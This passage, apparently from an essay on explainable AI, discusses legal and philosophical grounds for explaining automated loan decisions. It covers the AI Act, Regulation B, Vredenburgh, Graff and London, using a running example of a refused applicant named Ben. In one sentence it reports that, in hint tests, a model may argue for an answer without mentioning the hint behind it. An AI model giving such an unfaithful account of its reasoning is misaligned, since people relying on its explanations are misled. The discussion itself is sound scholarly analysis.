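| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender decides on the basis of the model's output and no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | A US lender refuses him credit | The specific principal reasons |

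"Your application did not meet our criteria" fails under all three. "We don't lend to people who have missed payments" is specific, but the model doesn't follow that rule, so it wouldn't describe the principles actually applied. "You had neither savings nor a clean record, and either would have been enough" should satisfy all three. Regulation B requires less. Under the commentary, a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a US lender could list Ben's savings and repayment record without telling him that savings alone would have got him the loan.

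Some lawyers doubt that individual explanations are the best protection. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want the harm put right, and that many lack the time or knowledge to use an explanation. An explanation of one decision also can't reveal a pattern across many. A rejected loan applicant could get an accurate explanation and still not know whether the lender refuses women or members of a minority more often than others with the same chance of repaying. An auditor has to compare decisions across groups to find that out.

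### Why anyone should owe Ben an explanation

These laws could be mistaken about what people deserve, and they don't cover every decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 for a moral right to explanation, based on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People spend much of their lives under institutions whose rules they didn't choose and often can't avoid. To look after their interests, they need to know the rules well enough to act on them before a decision and hold someone to account after it. If Ben knows that savings count, he can save before he applies again, and if he knows that the lender recorded missed payments, he can show that the bank reported them by mistake.

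The lender therefore has to give Ben more than a single reason picked from several, but not the weights of a network. Knowing the rule that any two of the three facts are enough would let him plan. To object to the rule itself, he would also need to know why the lender considers it fair. Clancey's students lacked the same kind of information about MYCIN.

Applicants who know the rules may game them, for example by borrowing money for a week to show savings. That is a reason to choose inputs that are hard to fake, and perhaps to withhold some details from everyone, but it hardly justifies telling a refused applicant nothing. The case is harder when a much more accurate model has no rule that anyone can state. Ben's interest in knowing the rules then competes with the interests of people who would get loans only under the more accurate model. Vredenburgh's argument shows that Ben's interest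 matters, but it doesn't settle how much weight that interest should get.

### Do models have reasons?

Holding someone to account usually involves asking for their reasons. Kevin Baum and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanation methods should supply a model's reasons, so that the person making the final decision can take responsibility for it. For example, a loan officer can't judge whether to agree with a system's recommendation to refuse a loan without knowing the reasons for it and comparing them with the other facts of the case. In the same year, John Zerilli argued that we can explain a model as we explain people, in terms of aims and beliefs, and needn't always describe its inner workings.

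Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that explanation methods do not give a model's reasons, because neither of the two main philosophical accounts of giving someone's reasons fits. On one account, a person's reasons are states that cause or dispose them to act, together with an attitude that something counts in favour of the action. A human officer who refuses Ben a loan because he missed payments takes the missed payments to count against lending. The model has states that cause its output, but it is unclear how these could amount to taking anything to count for or against a loan.

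On the other account, giving reasons means interpreting a decision so that it makes sense from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must then be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why missed payments should matter or whether they would matter after a serious illness. A list of attributions doesn't provide those answers. A chatbot would reply, but a fluent reply can be inaccurate. In hint tests, a model may argue for an answer without mentioning the hint that led it there. The decision-maker must also have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and Graff holds that black-box models have no such concerns.

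Baum and colleagues could drop the word "reasons" and keep much of their proposal. The officer needs to know which facts the model responded to, and can then judge whether they are good grounds for refusing Ben. A causal explanation provides those facts, and the reasons for the final decision are the officer's own. But when the officer simply follows the model's rule, this approach leaves no one to defend that rule except the lender, which would have to explain why it chose the model and its pass mark.

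Graff also warns that talk of a model's reasons may lead people to expect too much and rely on the model too heavily. An experiment could test this by describing the same attributions to one group as the model's reasons and to another as the inputs that affected its output.

### When accuracy may matter more

Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine it can be a mistake to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a full account of why it helps. They have good evidence that these drugs work, and that is what patients need most. Theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and they expected this to save lives.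 When researchers ran a controlled trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

The physicians Teach and Shortliffe surveyed wanted explanations, but an explanation that a doctor wants may not help the patient. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly concede that someone who only needs to know whether to rely on an output may not need a faithful explanation of it.

London's argument depends on having the right evidence of accuracy. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk was accurate on hospital records, but using it to decide whom to treat in a trial would have harmed patients. Doctors found the problem without a trial because they could read the model. So even someone who cares only about patients' health has a reason to want an explanation before a trial begins, although the trial is better evidence of whether the system helps.

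The argument is weaker for loans. A lender sees whether Ann repays but never learns whether Ben would have, so it can't tell directly from its records how often its refusals are mistakes. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, at some cost. Ben's interests also differ from the lender's in a way that a patient's and a doctor's usually don't. A model that predicts default correctly for 95% of applicants may be very good for the lender, but Ben can't use that figure to show that he is among the other 5%.
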